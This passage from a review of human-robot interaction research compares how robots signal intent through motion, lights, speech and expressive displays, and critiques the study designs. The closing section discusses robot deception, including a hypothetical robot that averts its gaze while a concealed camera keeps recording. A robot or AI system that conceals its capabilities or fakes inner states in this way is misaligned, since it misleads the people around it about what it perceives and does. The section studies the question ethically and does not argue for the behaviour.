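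Participants also saw how each task turned out. They rated a robot that looked pleased after succeeding or disappointed after failing as smarter than one that didn't react (4.72 versus 3.86). Success had almost the same effect, with robots that succeeded rated 4.74 and robots that failed rated 3.86.

### Body motion, lights, speech and text compared

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared four ways for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to announce the same actions. They filmed it at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian and starting to move. They made 78 clips of about ten seconds each and recruited 210 people online, who each watched ten of the clips.

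Spot signalled with its body by leaning or gesturing to one side before a turn, stretching forward before advancing, and bowing, crouching or sitting to give way. The lights pointed left or right or showed that the robot was yielding. The text and spoken messages used the same short phrases, such as "TURNING LEFT" or "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING". Within each scenario, the robot followed the same path whatever the signal.

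After each clip, participants chose what the robot would do next from six answers: turn left, turn right, move straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop or stay stopped, and "other". They then rated their confidence and their trust in the robot.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | about 4.7 |
| Body motion | about 44% | about 4.2 |
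| Lights | about 58% | not significantly different from no signal |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Someone guessing at random among the six answers would be right about 17% of the time, or 20% if they never chose "other". People who saw no signal therefore did no better than chance, and may have done slightly worse. That can happen if many people make the same wrong guess, such as that a robot walking forward will keep going.

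How Cohen and colleagues made the clips partly explains the low figure. The robot's path didn't change with the action, so a clip without a signal gave people very little information about what the robot would do next. A robot that was really about to turn might slow down or start to curve, and pedestrians could use that to predict the turn. The 14% is therefore not a reliable measure of how well people read an ordinary Spot.

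The way the researchers asked the question also favoured text and speech. Someone who reads "TURNING LEFT" can pick "Turn Left" from a list without understanding anything about how the robot moves. But words would have this advantage on a pavement too, at least for people who can read or hear them.

#### Confidence and accuracy

Without a signal, people were wrong about six times out of seven, yet their average confidence was above the middle of the scale. The few who guessed right can't account for this, because even if they had all given the maximum rating of 7, the people who guessed wrong would still have averaged about 4.3. They weren't certain, but they don't seem to have realised that they were doing no better than chance.

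Body motion roughly tripled people's accuracy in predicting the robot's next move but lowered their confidence. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't consistently find the movements reliable. But people were still wrong more than half the time, so their lower confidence was reasonable. People may realise there is something to interpret when a robot leans or crouches, but not when it simply walks along.

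The researchers report only averages, so we can't tell whether the people who misread the body motion were also less confident. The average of 4.2 would fit with confidence of about 2 for wrong guesses and 7 for right ones, which would be close to ideal. It would fit equally well with everyone giving about a 4 whether they were right or wrong. Whether people are less confident when they are wrong matters more for safety than the average, because someone who knows they are unsure can wait.

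The trust ratings changed less. Participants rated how far they would trust the robot to move safely around people, and the ratings averaged about 4.5 without a signal and above 5 with text or speech. Body motion didn't raise them. None of the differences between conditions was statistically significant, and nobody had to rely on the robot.

#### Should motion do most of the work?

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that a robot should make itself understandable mainly through its motion. It says explicit cues should clarify the next action when there is uncertainty, and the robot should yield or ask for clarification if its motion can't resolve that uncertainty. The results for Spot seem to contradict the emphasis on motion, since people predicted Spot's next move correctly twice as often with text as with body motion.

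Cohen and colleagues tested postures added to a fixed path, and they didn't optimise the postures for legibility. They also didn't test whether Spot could signal a left turn by bearing left early. Body motion has practical advantages that their scores don't measure. It needs no shared language or extra hardware, and people can see it from many sides.

Lights came between body motion and words, and an experiment with a real robot arm gives some support for preferring lights to motion. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers* (Nukala, Sushma and colleagues, 2025) describes this 2021 experiment, in which people sorted coloured blocks near the robot. Of the motion and light signals they saw, an LED bracelet close to the robot's hand was the most noticeable and the least confusing.

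#### Signals that agree and signals that conflict

Some of the Spot clips combined signals with the same meaning, such as a lean to the left with a left-hand light. Adding a second signal didn't raise accuracy for any of the explicit channels, but people were most confident, at about 6.1, when they saw two explicit signals together.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that several simultaneous signals may be harder to process. A simpler explanation is that people already reached 88% with text alone, and a light that means "left" adds nothing to the word "left". With the humanoid robot NICO, however, Lúčny and colleagues found that people guessed a spot more accurately when the robot both looked and pointed at it than when it did only one. Pointing led people to guess too far to one side, and gaze seems to have reduced that error. It makes more sense to add a signal that supplies something the first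 one lacks than to repeat a clear message.

In other clips the signals contradicted each other, for example when the text announced a right turn while the body turned left. Cohen and colleagues give two accounts of these clips that are hard to reconcile. In their results, they report that conflict lowered confidence, more sharply when the body contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals disagreed. In their discussion, they write that conflict did not reduce confidence relative to the clips without a signal, and that its impact was smaller than they had expected.

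Both statements could be true if conflicting signals left people less confident than matching signals did, but no less confident than no signal. In that case, the results on confidence would support the researchers' hypothesis that conflicting signals would do worse than matching ones, and the researchers would be playing down a finding they had predicted. Their remarks on trust have a similar problem. They report that conflicting signals reduced trust slightly, but also that people trusted the robot least when it gave no signal, so the reduction must again be relative to matching signals.

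They also report that people predicted more accurately with every kind of signal, including conflicting ones, than with no signal. But they don't explain which answer counted as correct when the text and the body pointed in opposite directions. If the text's answer always counted as correct, for example, a high score would show only that people believe words over posture.

### What changes outside the video

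Nukala and colleagues studied people who were busy, unlike participants who have only a ten-second clip to watch. Twenty-four participants played a typing game on their phones while a Temi service robot brought them two cups. The robot indicated the right cup with a picture and a message on its screen, by speaking, or by bowing and turning so that the right cup was nearer. Speech was good at getting people's attention, but participants rated the screen as the clearest way of showing which cup to take, followed by speech and then movement.

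This is the same order as for Spot, which is some evidence that the order doesn't depend on full attention. But these were ratings of clarity, and the participants were not as distracted as a person on a pavement might be. They knew the robot would come once in every round of typing, and it made a sound on arrival before it showed them anything. A pedestrian looking at a phone gets no such warning and may never look at the screen.

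Even an attentive pedestrian may not be able to read a robot's display. Cohen and colleagues enlarged the display in their videos and kept it visible, whereas a real one might be too far away, face the wrong way or use a language the person doesn't know. Traffic noise could drown out speech. The researchers accept that online video may overestimate how well explicit signals work. Body motion might lose less of its effectiveness outdoors, though a slight lean is easy to miss too.

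Participants in these experiments also get help that bystanders don't. The people who watched Spot first saw a diagram that introduced the robot and its signals, then chose from a list of possible actions. People who watched a dot head for one of two goals would have been right half the time by guessing. A bystander has to think of the possibilities alone, and may not think of the right one. Few people who described the PR2's behaviour in their own words recognised that it was ushering someone in. People who had no marked targets to choose from were still more than eight centimetres off after seeing 80% of NICO's reach.

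Finally, a viewer can guess wrong without getting hurt. Kebüde and colleagues offered a gift card to one of their three best guessers to encourage fast and accurate answers, which is sensible if the aim is to measure how early a movement becomes clear. But a person near a real robot can often step back and wait, and should if a wrong guess could put them in its way. When people guess in front of a screen may therefore be a poor guide to when they would act near a robot.

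People's responses to a robot also depend on what they have seen it do before. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a real robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could take hold of the arm and redirect it whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. The robot was set to get 75% of its placements right for some participants and 25% for others. People who supervised the worse robot tended to hold back corrections it needed, while those who supervised the better one were more prone to correct it unnecessarily. Both results were the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had predicted.

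## Experiments in which people work or walk alongside a robot

A person walking towards a robot has to step to one side or the other, and if the robot responds to people, that step changes its path. Someone guessing the robot's intent from a video has no such effect. For example, if a robot drifts towards one wall of a corridor, a pedestrian might take this as a signal and move towards the other wall. The robot then has a clear path along its wall and stays there, so the pedestrian's prediction turns out to be correct partly because the pedestrian acted on it. If both move to the same side instead, they may both correct at the same moment and block each other again.

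Researchers measure what people do, such as how soon they start their own part of a job or how smoothly they walk, because a robot that adapts like this leaves no fixed right answer to score people against. These experiments can also reveal drawbacks that a guessing task misses, including the time a robot loses by moving in a clearer but less direct way.

### Starting before the robot has finished

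Dragan tested legible reaching in a mock coffee shop. The robot HERB fetched a coloured cup for each tea order, while a participant gathered the ingredients for that cup from colour-coded bins. Participants could start only once they worked out which cup HERB was reaching for. Eighteen people did the task three times, with HERB moving legibly, predictably or "functionally", meaning its planner avoided collisions but did not account for how the movement looked. HERB did not respond to the participants, so that everyone saw the same movements.

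The main test was the third order, in which the two possible cups stood close together and far from the robot. When HERB moved legibly rather than predictably, people identified the right cup in a third less time, and 17 of the 18 were faster. In the first order, where the cups were well apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well, as the model predicts.

But people lost much of this head start. They took slightly longer to gather the ingredients after a legible reach, and the average time to finish the order was not significantly shorter. Videos showed that some people picked the right cup early, then looked back at the robot to make sure. An experiment that stopped at the first correct guess would not have shown this. Legible motion may still save a little time that the statistical test didn't detect, since 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with it, which would be unlikely by chance.

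Working with HERB also changed what people thought of its motion. Viewers in the earlier online study had generally rated the direct reach as closer to what they expected, but Dragan's participants tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable. Some mistakenly said that the direct reach had first headed for the wrong cup. Dragan suggests that people come to see a movement as natural when it helps them do their job.

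Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible robot, but they did not rate it significantly higher than the predictable one for trust or safety. Most were comfortable even beside the robot when it used the erratic functional motion. Dragan thinks the laboratory setting may have led participants to trust the robot too much.

### What clearer motion costs

Dragan made all of HERB's movements last equally long, so a longer legible path couldn't take more time. *Legible Shared Autonomy* did measure the extra time. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. Engineers develop these systems mainly for people with motor impairments, who may find constant steering tiring. But if the robot's help looks the same for two neighbouring objects, the user can't tell whether it is safe to let go of the joystick. When the researchers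 paused a simulated version halfway, people using standard assistance thought the robot had understood them in only 38 of 100 trials.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes, eight centimetres apart. The arm followed a weighted mix of the user's command and the robot's own. The robot's share grew as it became more confident about which box the user wanted and as the arm came closer to that box. If the user let go, the robot took over completely. In half of the ten trials, the robot also moved legibly, to show which box it had inferred.

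With this legible assistance, people's average joystick input fell by 27%, while the average time to reach the box rose by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The input figure is averaged over the duration of the task, and because the task took longer, total steering fell by less, roughly 18% if one multiplies the averages. People rated the legible robot as more intuitive (8.3 out of 10, against 5.1). An extra second seems acceptable for someone who finds steering exhausting, but it might not be for a factory robot that makes the same reach thousands of times a day.

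The researchers believe people steered less because they could see that the robot had guessed correctly. This is likely, given how much better people identified the robot's guess in the simulation. But the researchers didn't stop the real arm to ask people what it had guessed, because stopping it could have been dangerous. People may also have steered less because they were giving in to a robot that moved assertively, which would matter if the robot were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test confident wrong guesses, and that clear, forceful motion could make such guesses harder for a user to ignore.

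A robot that pauses to let someone pass also loses time. Reinhardt and Bengler compared two fixed versions of a delivery robot's back-off before the virtual-reality study in which people adjusted it. The robot reversed 19 centimetres in one second in the short version and 54 centimetres in three seconds in the long one. The long version was less efficient for the people interpreting it, so a larger gesture isn't necessarily better.

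When people later set the minimum distance themselves, they chose 64 centimetres on average, which is closer to the long version. But they also chose much higher speeds, so the robot's movements lasted only about one second, like the short version. Reinhardt and Bengler suggest that duration may matter more than distance. However, this compares two different experiments, and people stood still while they adjusted the robot. A longer reversal would not have delayed them as it would a person waiting to go through a door.

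### Which side the robot will pass on

Goyal and colleagues studied robots and people who responded to each other. In their first study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting stickers on an easel at each end as if inspecting a factory. A wheeled Stretch 2 robot always travelled in the opposite direction, so they met head-on. Each person completed five trials of six crossings, and the robot used a different strategy in each trial:

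- It signalled its destination.
- It signalled a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random.
- It predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other.
- It used social momentum, which strengthens whichever passing side is starting to emerge.
- It avoided collisions without trying to signal anything.

The researchers measured how smoothly people walked by their average acceleration, since braking or dodging raises it. People walked more smoothly with each of the three passing-side strategies than when the robot signalled its destination or gave no signal. The strategies did not significantly affect how much people turned unnecessarily.

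Goyal and colleagues also calculated, moment by moment, how close the person and robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They recorded how long before the closest approach this predicted gap rose above 80 centimetres and stayed above it. They estimated the robot's share of the avoidance by comparing what each party did with what would have happened if that party had kept its speed and direction.

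| Robot's strategy | Competence (1 to 9) | Discomfort (1 to 9) | Safe gap settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive passing side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Random passing side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

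The robot moved at up to 0.33 metres per second, and people walked at about 1.1 metres per second. At these speeds, the person and the robot were still more than two metres apart when they settled on a safe gap with social momentum. When the robot signalled its destination instead, they settled on a safe gap only as they were about to pass.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the time in the table as showing how early people commit to a side. But the predicted gap also depends on the robot, so a robot that swings wide early will improve the time even if the pedestrian walks straight on. Social momentum produced the widest and earliest swings. The robot's swing probably doesn't explain the whole result, since people still did more than three quarters of the avoiding with every strategy. The researchers also added this measure and the robot's share of the avoiding after seeing their other results,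 so both need confirming in a new experiment.

Signalling the robot's destination was no better than signalling nothing, and the robot contributed significantly less to avoiding collisions. It drove almost straight down the hallway, and one participant complained that it "took the same path I was moving".

Surprisingly, people gave all five strategies similar ratings when asked whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go. The wording may explain this, because "where the robot wants to go" sounds like its destination, which was obvious throughout, while the strategies differed mainly in how clearly they showed which side the robot would pass on. Researchers who borrow this question from studies of reaching may therefore ask pedestrians about the wrong kind of intent.

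#### Could the custom of keeping to one side explain the results?

Pedestrians often keep to a customary side, so a robot that does the same might seem easy to read only because it does what they expect. Such a custom did influence people in the hallway, where 69% of all encounters ended with the pair passing on the same side.

The robot with a randomly assigned side is the best test of whether custom explains the advantage of signalling a side. Only 51% of its encounters ended on the customary side, yet people and robot settled on a safe gap almost a second earlier than when the robot gave no signal. People kept to the customary side most often when the robot signalled its destination (81%) or nothing (76%), and those were the strategies under which people and robot settled on a safe gap latest. Custom therefore can't explain the advantage. The even split also suggests that people were willing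 to give up their usual side when the robot clearly took it.

The two adaptive strategies did best in the competence ratings, but the reason is harder to explain. They made clear which side the robot would take, but they also adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer. People may have liked them simply because the robot got out of their way. Goyal and colleagues accept that their design can't separate these two explanations. To do so, they would need a robot that chooses its side in the same adaptive way but doesn't exaggerate its movement to show it.

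#### Distracted pedestrians

In the second study, another 45 people listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions on a phone as they walked. The robot used either social momentum, the adaptive passing side or no signal. The researchers compared the results with those of the undistracted people in the first study.

Distracted people again accelerated less when the robot signalled a side, although only the difference between social momentum and no signal was statistically significant. They and the robot settled on a safe gap 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with social momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive passing side and 0.81 seconds with no signal. Yet they did not rate the three strategies significantly differently. From questionnaires alone, Goyal and colleagues would have concluded that legible motion does nothing for distracted pedestrians. They suggest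 that people may respond to movement at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what the robot intends.

The researchers had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this. Social momentum seemed to help fast walkers most, possibly because they have less time to react, but the overall test for an effect of speed was not significant.

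The distraction was also fairly mild. It roughly doubled people's ratings of mental demand, from 4.1 to 8.6 on a 21-point scale, but 91% of the distracted participants got a perfect score on the listening task. They walked more slowly than the attentive group and settled on a safe gap earlier, even when the robot gave no signal (0.81 seconds against 0.28). Their slower pace explains only a little of that difference, so they may have been giving the robot extra room because they knew they were distracted. They also heard a gong when the robot was ready to move. The study therefore shows that legible motion can help people who are dividing their attention between a robot and something else, but not whether it helps pedestrians who haven't noticed the robot.

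### Lights that people had to learn

In *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018) tested car-style turn signals on a robot with 13 people. Some thought the flashing side showed where the robot was going, while others thought it showed which side they should take. The researchers had expected people to understand the signal immediately because it is so familiar from cars. People who interpret it in these two ways move in opposite directions, and those who choose the wrong interpretation walk into the robot's path.

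The researchers then had 40 people walk down a corridor towards the robot, ten in each of four conditions. The corridor was so narrow that a person and the robot could pass only by taking opposite sides. The robot always moved to the side people usually take, and turned too late for them to react to the turn itself. Unless they understood the light or happened to choose the other side, they ended up in a conflict, in which someone had to stop or swerve at the last moment.

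Every encounter ended in conflict when the robot had no light. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018), a later account of the experiment, reports that 90% still did when the robot used one. The conflict rate fell to 20% if the robot had already changed lanes once with its light flashing, while it was still at the far end of the corridor. Nobody told people to watch or explained what the light meant.

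This demonstration also showed people that the robot could change lanes, and gave it a curvier path, which might have made them more careful. But when the robot gave the same demonstration without the light, 70% of encounters still ended in conflict, so the demonstration seems to have worked mainly by teaching people what the light meant. One demonstration was enough, but people in a busy building may meet the robot before they have seen one.

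In *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a cue that people might understand without being taught. A screen mounted on the robot showed an animated head that turned towards the side the robot was about to take. They analysed results from 27 people, each of whom met the robot once. All 11 who saw a turn signal instead came into conflict with the robot, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw the head turn.

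Hart and colleagues had reason to expect gaze to work, because they had already tested it among people. In a university hallway, two researchers walked towards 220 pedestrians while looking where they were going, looking the other way or looking at a phone. They bumped into, brushed against or had to dodge the pedestrian in 25% of encounters when they looked where they were going, 28% when they looked at a phone and 48% when they looked the other way. Misleading gaze therefore seems to cause more trouble than no gaze.

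But the robot experiment gave people very little time. The robot started signalling at four metres and turned at 2.75 metres, which takes about 0.6 seconds at the robot's speed and an ordinary walking pace. In that time the light could flash about once, and the head, which needed 1.5 seconds to turn, would have been less than halfway round. In the earlier experiment the light had started at seven metres, which gave people about two seconds. The researchers also removed the screen when they tested the light, so the comparison was between a robot with a face and one without. The result is good evidence that people can pick up a head turn quickly, but weaker evidence that they would understand it better than a light given more time.

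Another experiment, described by Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, found the opposite. A mobile robot's turn indicator communicated its intent better than its gaze did and made people more comfortable. In their own study, participants found light signals on a car easy to interpret after a short training course. Differences in design or in what people already knew about the signals could explain the conflict. Designers shouldn't assume that either gaze or lights will always work better.

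A light's position may also matter. In the block-sorting experiment by LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues, an LED bracelet near the robot's hand did best, but *Robot Intent Signaling*, a summary of that work, describes this result only as a trend. The position is still sensible, since people working at a table are already looking there.

People who have learned what a light means on one robot can misread it on another. *Human-Robot Communication* notes that robots use the same combinations of features, such as colour and flashing, for different operating states, and suggests standardising them. Someone who learns that a light flashing on one side means "I am going this way" could walk into the next robot if its designers used the same light to mean "please pass here".

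### How the results compare with watching studies

Both kinds of experiment suggest that exaggerated motion helps mainly when a direct path would leave people unsure. Their results on lights seem to differ, but so did what participants knew beforehand. People who watched videos of Spot predicted its next move correctly from its lights more than half the time, but they already knew its signals from a diagram. The corridor robot's turn signal hardly helped people who hadn't seen it demonstrated. Spot's viewers were more like the people who had already seen the corridor robot use its light, so the video result probably overestimates how well a stranger would understand Spot.

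In-person experiments have limits too. Fernandez and colleagues excluded the results of four people who stopped in front of the robot to test what it would do. This is reasonable in a study of passing, but some bystanders do behave that way. In both corridor experiments, the robot stopped if it came within a metre of someone, so people risked little by misreading it. Most of the experiments had between 10 and 18 people per condition, and the 45 participants in the hallway studies were mostly young adults. Each experiment tested one robot, usually a slow one, so it is unclear whether the results would hold for a fast delivery robot or a heavy humanoid.

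The sessions were also too short to show what people do once a robot is familiar. Dragan's participants looked back to check that they had read HERB correctly, which used up some of the time they had gained by starting early. After a month of correct guesses they might stop checking, which would save that time but make them slower to notice when the robot was reaching for something else.

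## Robots that show feelings: what people infer, and whether it deceives them

When a robot droops after a failure or tilts its head at an unfamiliar object, people readily describe it as sad or curious. Researchers who study such displays mostly ask people how much they like the robot, what character it seems to have and how far they trust it. They seldom ask people what they expect the robot to do next. The displays also raise the ethical question of whether they deceive people, since there may be no feeling behind them.

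### A lamp with a personality

Researchers at Apple built a robot shaped like a desk lamp, inspired by the lamps in Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* It has an arm with six joints and a head that holds a light, a projector and a camera. In *ELEGNT*, Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025) propose giving each movement a score F for completing the task and a score E for expressing intention, attention, attitude or emotion. The robot should maximise F + γE, where the designer chooses γ. When γ is zero, only the task counts, and higher values give expression more weight.

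In practice, the researchers and animators designed the movements by hand, using the formula as a guide. Unlike the legibility score, E contains no model of what an observer would conclude from a movement. Hu and colleagues propose to measure E by people's impressions, such as how intelligent the robot seems and how connected they feel to it. A movement could therefore have a high E because it makes the lamp likeable, even if people could predict the lamp's next action no better.

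To test the idea, they showed 21 people from their own organisation videos of the lamp doing six tasks, each in two versions.

| Task | Functional version | What the expressive version added |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting an object for a photograph | Moves where the user points | Leans towards the object and looks back at the user |
| Projecting instructions | Moves into position and projects a video | Looks at what the user is doing |
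| Reporting that a spot is out of reach | Reaches towards it, then announces the error | Hesitates, stretches, looks back and shakes its head |
| Reminding the user to drink | Points at the cup, lights up and speaks | Pushes the cup over and looks at the user |
| Conversation | Speaks | Looks, points, dances and hangs its head |
| Playing music | Plays without moving | Dances in time |

Participants rated each video from 0 to 100 on six qualities. The expressive lamp averaged 56 and the functional one 29. The difference was clearest for whether the lamp seemed to have a character and least clear for whether it seemed intelligent. In the reminder, conversation and music tasks, the expressive lamp scored significantly higher on all six qualities. In the three practical tasks, it did not score significantly higher on intelligence, engagement or people's willingness to use it.

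The large gains in the sociable tasks are hard to interpret. During the music and the conversation, the functional lamp hardly moved, so people may have preferred any movement to none. In the reminder task, the expressive lamp also helped by pushing the cup over to the person. Everyone saw both versions, so they could probably guess which one the researchers hoped they would like.

Participants did not have to predict what the lamp would do, but their comments suggest that expressive movement could make prediction easier or harder. In the photography task, one participant liked the way the lamp looked back at the user, as if to ask whether the light was right. Another found the expressive lamp less "predictable" there, and a third wanted it to make only the movements the job required. One person warned that users might tolerate the extra movement once, for its novelty, and then grow impatient.

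People read feelings into even the functional version of the lamp, which left out the expression. When it stretched towards a spot it couldn't reach, one participant thought it was struggling. Another complained that it didn't seem to care whether the user drank the water.

Some participants called the expressive movements fake. One objected to the lamp "looking" at some notes because its head seemed to have no camera. The head did contain a camera, but the team had recorded the movements in advance, so the participant was probably right that the lamp wasn't turning its head in response to anything it saw.

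### Motion that shows doubt

Expression could be more useful if it showed people when a robot is unsure. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, point out that a robot that always moves the same way may look more certain and capable than it is. They propose that a robot arm show its uncertainty in how it approaches an object.

They split the velocity of the robot's hand, v, into a part directed at the target and a part at right angles to it, v⊥. If g is the line from the hand to the target and ĝ is its direction, then

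$$\rho = v \cdot \hat{g}, \qquad \|\omega\| = \frac{\|v_\perp\|}{\|g\|}$$

Here ρ is how fast the hand approaches the target, and ω is how fast it circles the target. A "confident" arm keeps ρ positive and ω near zero, so it moves straight towards the target. A "curious" arm also keeps approaching, but circles to view the target from different angles. A "hesitant" arm repeatedly pauses and backs off, so ρ keeps changing sign. A "fearful" arm retreats abruptly and shivers.

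The researchers showed animations of these four movements to 55 people and asked what state each expressed. Most chose the intended answer: 47 for the confident arm, 38 for the fearful one, 34 for the hesitant one and 29 for the curious one. The four videos played side by side and all four labels were among the options, so some people may have worked out the harder ones by elimination. But they had first described each video in their own words, and the most common words were "confident", "scared", "confused" and "curious" respectively.

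Some mistakes would matter more than others near a real robot. Fourteen people thought the hesitant arm was fearful, which is probably harmless because hesitant and fearful arms both stop and back off. Thirteen thought the curious arm was hesitant. The curious arm never retreats, so these people might expect it to back away when it was about to move closer.

Bector and colleagues also compared pairs of videos that differed in only one respect, and 13 of the 20 changes made the robot's apparent state look significantly more intense. For example, 54 of the 55 participants thought an arm that retreated five times was more hesitant than one that retreated once. Designers could use such changes to show degrees of doubt.

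However, the movements don't yet reflect any actual uncertainty in the robot. The researchers set them by hand and acknowledge that their model can't yet choose a movement based on how uncertain the robot is. The experiment shows that people recognise hesitation in an arm, but it doesn't show that they can use this to predict when the arm will fail.

### Showing what a robot cannot do

Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, checked people's conclusions against the facts. They wanted a robot that can't complete a task to show what it was trying to do and why it couldn't. If a cup is too heavy for a robot and the robot just stops, onlookers see a motionless hand on the cup. They might think the robot is about to lift it, or that its software has crashed.

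Their method keeps the hand where it got stuck and moves the rest of the robot as the hand would have moved. The hand is stuck at x_f and should have reached x_d. The planner looks for a smooth, collision-free movement that minimises

$$\sum_b -\,\|\Delta_b\|\,\|x_d - x_f\|\,(\cos\theta_b)^k$$

where Δ_b is how far a body part b (the elbow, shoulder or base) moves, and θ_b is the angle between that movement and the one the hand should have made. Larger movements in the right direction therefore score better. In the experiments k was 3, so a movement 60 degrees off course counted only an eighth as much as one of the same size in the right direction. When the cup is too heavy, the robot's elbow rises while its hand stays put. When a shelf won't budge, the robot's body moves forward against it.

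The researchers showed videos of a simulated PR2 to 120 people online. Half saw these attempts, and the rest saw the robot repeatedly reach the point of failure and back off. When people ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the attempts put the correct one first, compared with 60% of the others. The attempts helped most when the robot was trying to push a shelf, because a hand resting on a shelf gives little sign of the goal. People could usually tell that the robot was trying to lift a cup even without seeing the attempts.

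They also got better at identifying the cause. Among five possible explanations, the correct one rose from an average rank of 3.0 to 2.0. It might have risen further without a nearly equivalent explanation on the list, that the robot wasn't strong enough. The method doesn't try to rule that explanation out.

This helps people understand what the robot has failed to do, but Kwon and colleagues didn't ask people what it would do next, such as try again or let go of the cup. They hoped people would also become better at judging which other tasks the robot could manage, but didn't test this.

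Participants also compared the two robots directly and found the one that showed its attempts more trustworthy and a better teammate, although both had failed at the same task. The ratings don't show whether people preferred it because they could see its problem and knew how to help, which may be reasonable, or because they took its clearer failure as a sign of greater ability, which would lead them to overtrust it.

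The method is also limited to tasks in which the hand can't move any further. It can't show that a robot has failed to grasp or notice something. A bystander would particularly want to know that a robot hasn't noticed them, but a robot can't signal the presence of a person it hasn't detected.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an expressive robot turns out to be unreliable. They had 50 men talk with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. With half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh". With the others, it spoke the same scripted lines but kept still.

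In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the sessions lasted about two and a half hours, and each man had three interactions with Pepper. They chatted for four minutes, then he chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's opinion. In the third interaction, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad reasoning.

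The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain with a sensor worn on the forehead. They also measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, asked about trust and rapport, and counted how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

Once Pepper started making mistakes, its influence on decisions fell by more than half, and reported trust fell sharply in both groups. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* (2026), which tested robots that don't look human, likewise reports that people found incorrect behaviour the least trustworthy.

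It is less clear how much worse the damage was for the expressive robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and further. But four of the researchers write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) that mistakes damaged trust and influence with or without expression, and that expression changed how people's brains responded to them. The abstract of their paper calls errors by expressive robots "disproportionately damaging to trust", but the specific differences it lists are in brain activity and its links with oxytocin. The safest conclusion is that trust fell in both groups and that expression changed the brain activity that accompanied the fall.

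When the expressive version of the Pepper robot made mistakes, activity rose in two brain regions, one involved in noticing broken expectations and the other in working out what someone else intends. Oxytocin, best known for its role in bonding, rose with both versions of the robot, according to Drexel University. When Pepper was expressive, men with higher oxytocin trusted it less and took less of its advice. The researchers suggest that the hormone acts as a warning signal in this case.

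The researchers interpret these results as a sign that people treat an expressive robot's mistake as a breach of social norms rather than a technical fault. This is possible, but a robot that nods attentively and then interrupts is also more confusing than one that never seemed to be listening. Confusion could produce similar brain activity without any sense of betrayal. The researchers describe the proposed link from brain activity to hormone to behaviour as exploratory, and it is based on about 25 young men in the expressive group. The mistakes also came last, when everyone had been in the laboratory longest, though further analyses with the order varied pointed weakly in the same direction.

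People were right to trust Pepper less, because it was giving bad advice. If expression made people quicker to stop relying on an unreliable robot, it would help them calibrate their trust. The study did not measure whether Pepper's nods and gestures helped anyone predict that it was about to go wrong. The gestures were unlikely to have revealed a fault in the robot, because a hidden operator followed the same script for both versions.

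### The argument that such displays deceive people

A lamp that hangs its head looks sad, though there is no reason to think it feels anything. The case against such displays runs roughly as follows:

1. The display implies that the robot has a certain feeling or ability.
2. The robot doesn't have it.
3. People act on what the display implies.

If all three are true, the display misleads people and affects what they do. Whether this counts as deception depends partly on whether deception requires intent. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that it doesn't. They focus on the person who ends up with a false belief, and consider the deception wrong if it harms individuals or society.

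The philosopher John Danaher sets a stricter test in *Robot Betrayal*. He says a robot deceives if its use of a signal violates people's usual expectations of that signal and serves some further end of the robot or of someone behind it. Suppose a worker thinks Digit 5 crouches out of fear, but its engineers only wanted to make it safer. This could be deception under Sharkey and Sharkey's account, but it seems not to be under Danaher's. Their broader account is more useful for safety, because a misled worker is in the same danger whatever the engineers intended.

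Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception by what the signal is about:

- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot misleads a patient about their health to sell unnecessary treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals one that it has.

Danaher takes his example of hidden state deception from Margot Kaminski and colleagues, who imagine a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger developed this worry into a broader account of *dishonest anthropomorphism*, the use of humanlike features to mislead people about what a robot is or does. Danaher objects that this label does not distinguish pretending to have an ability from hiding one. He thinks hiding one is much worse, and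 calls it betrayal.

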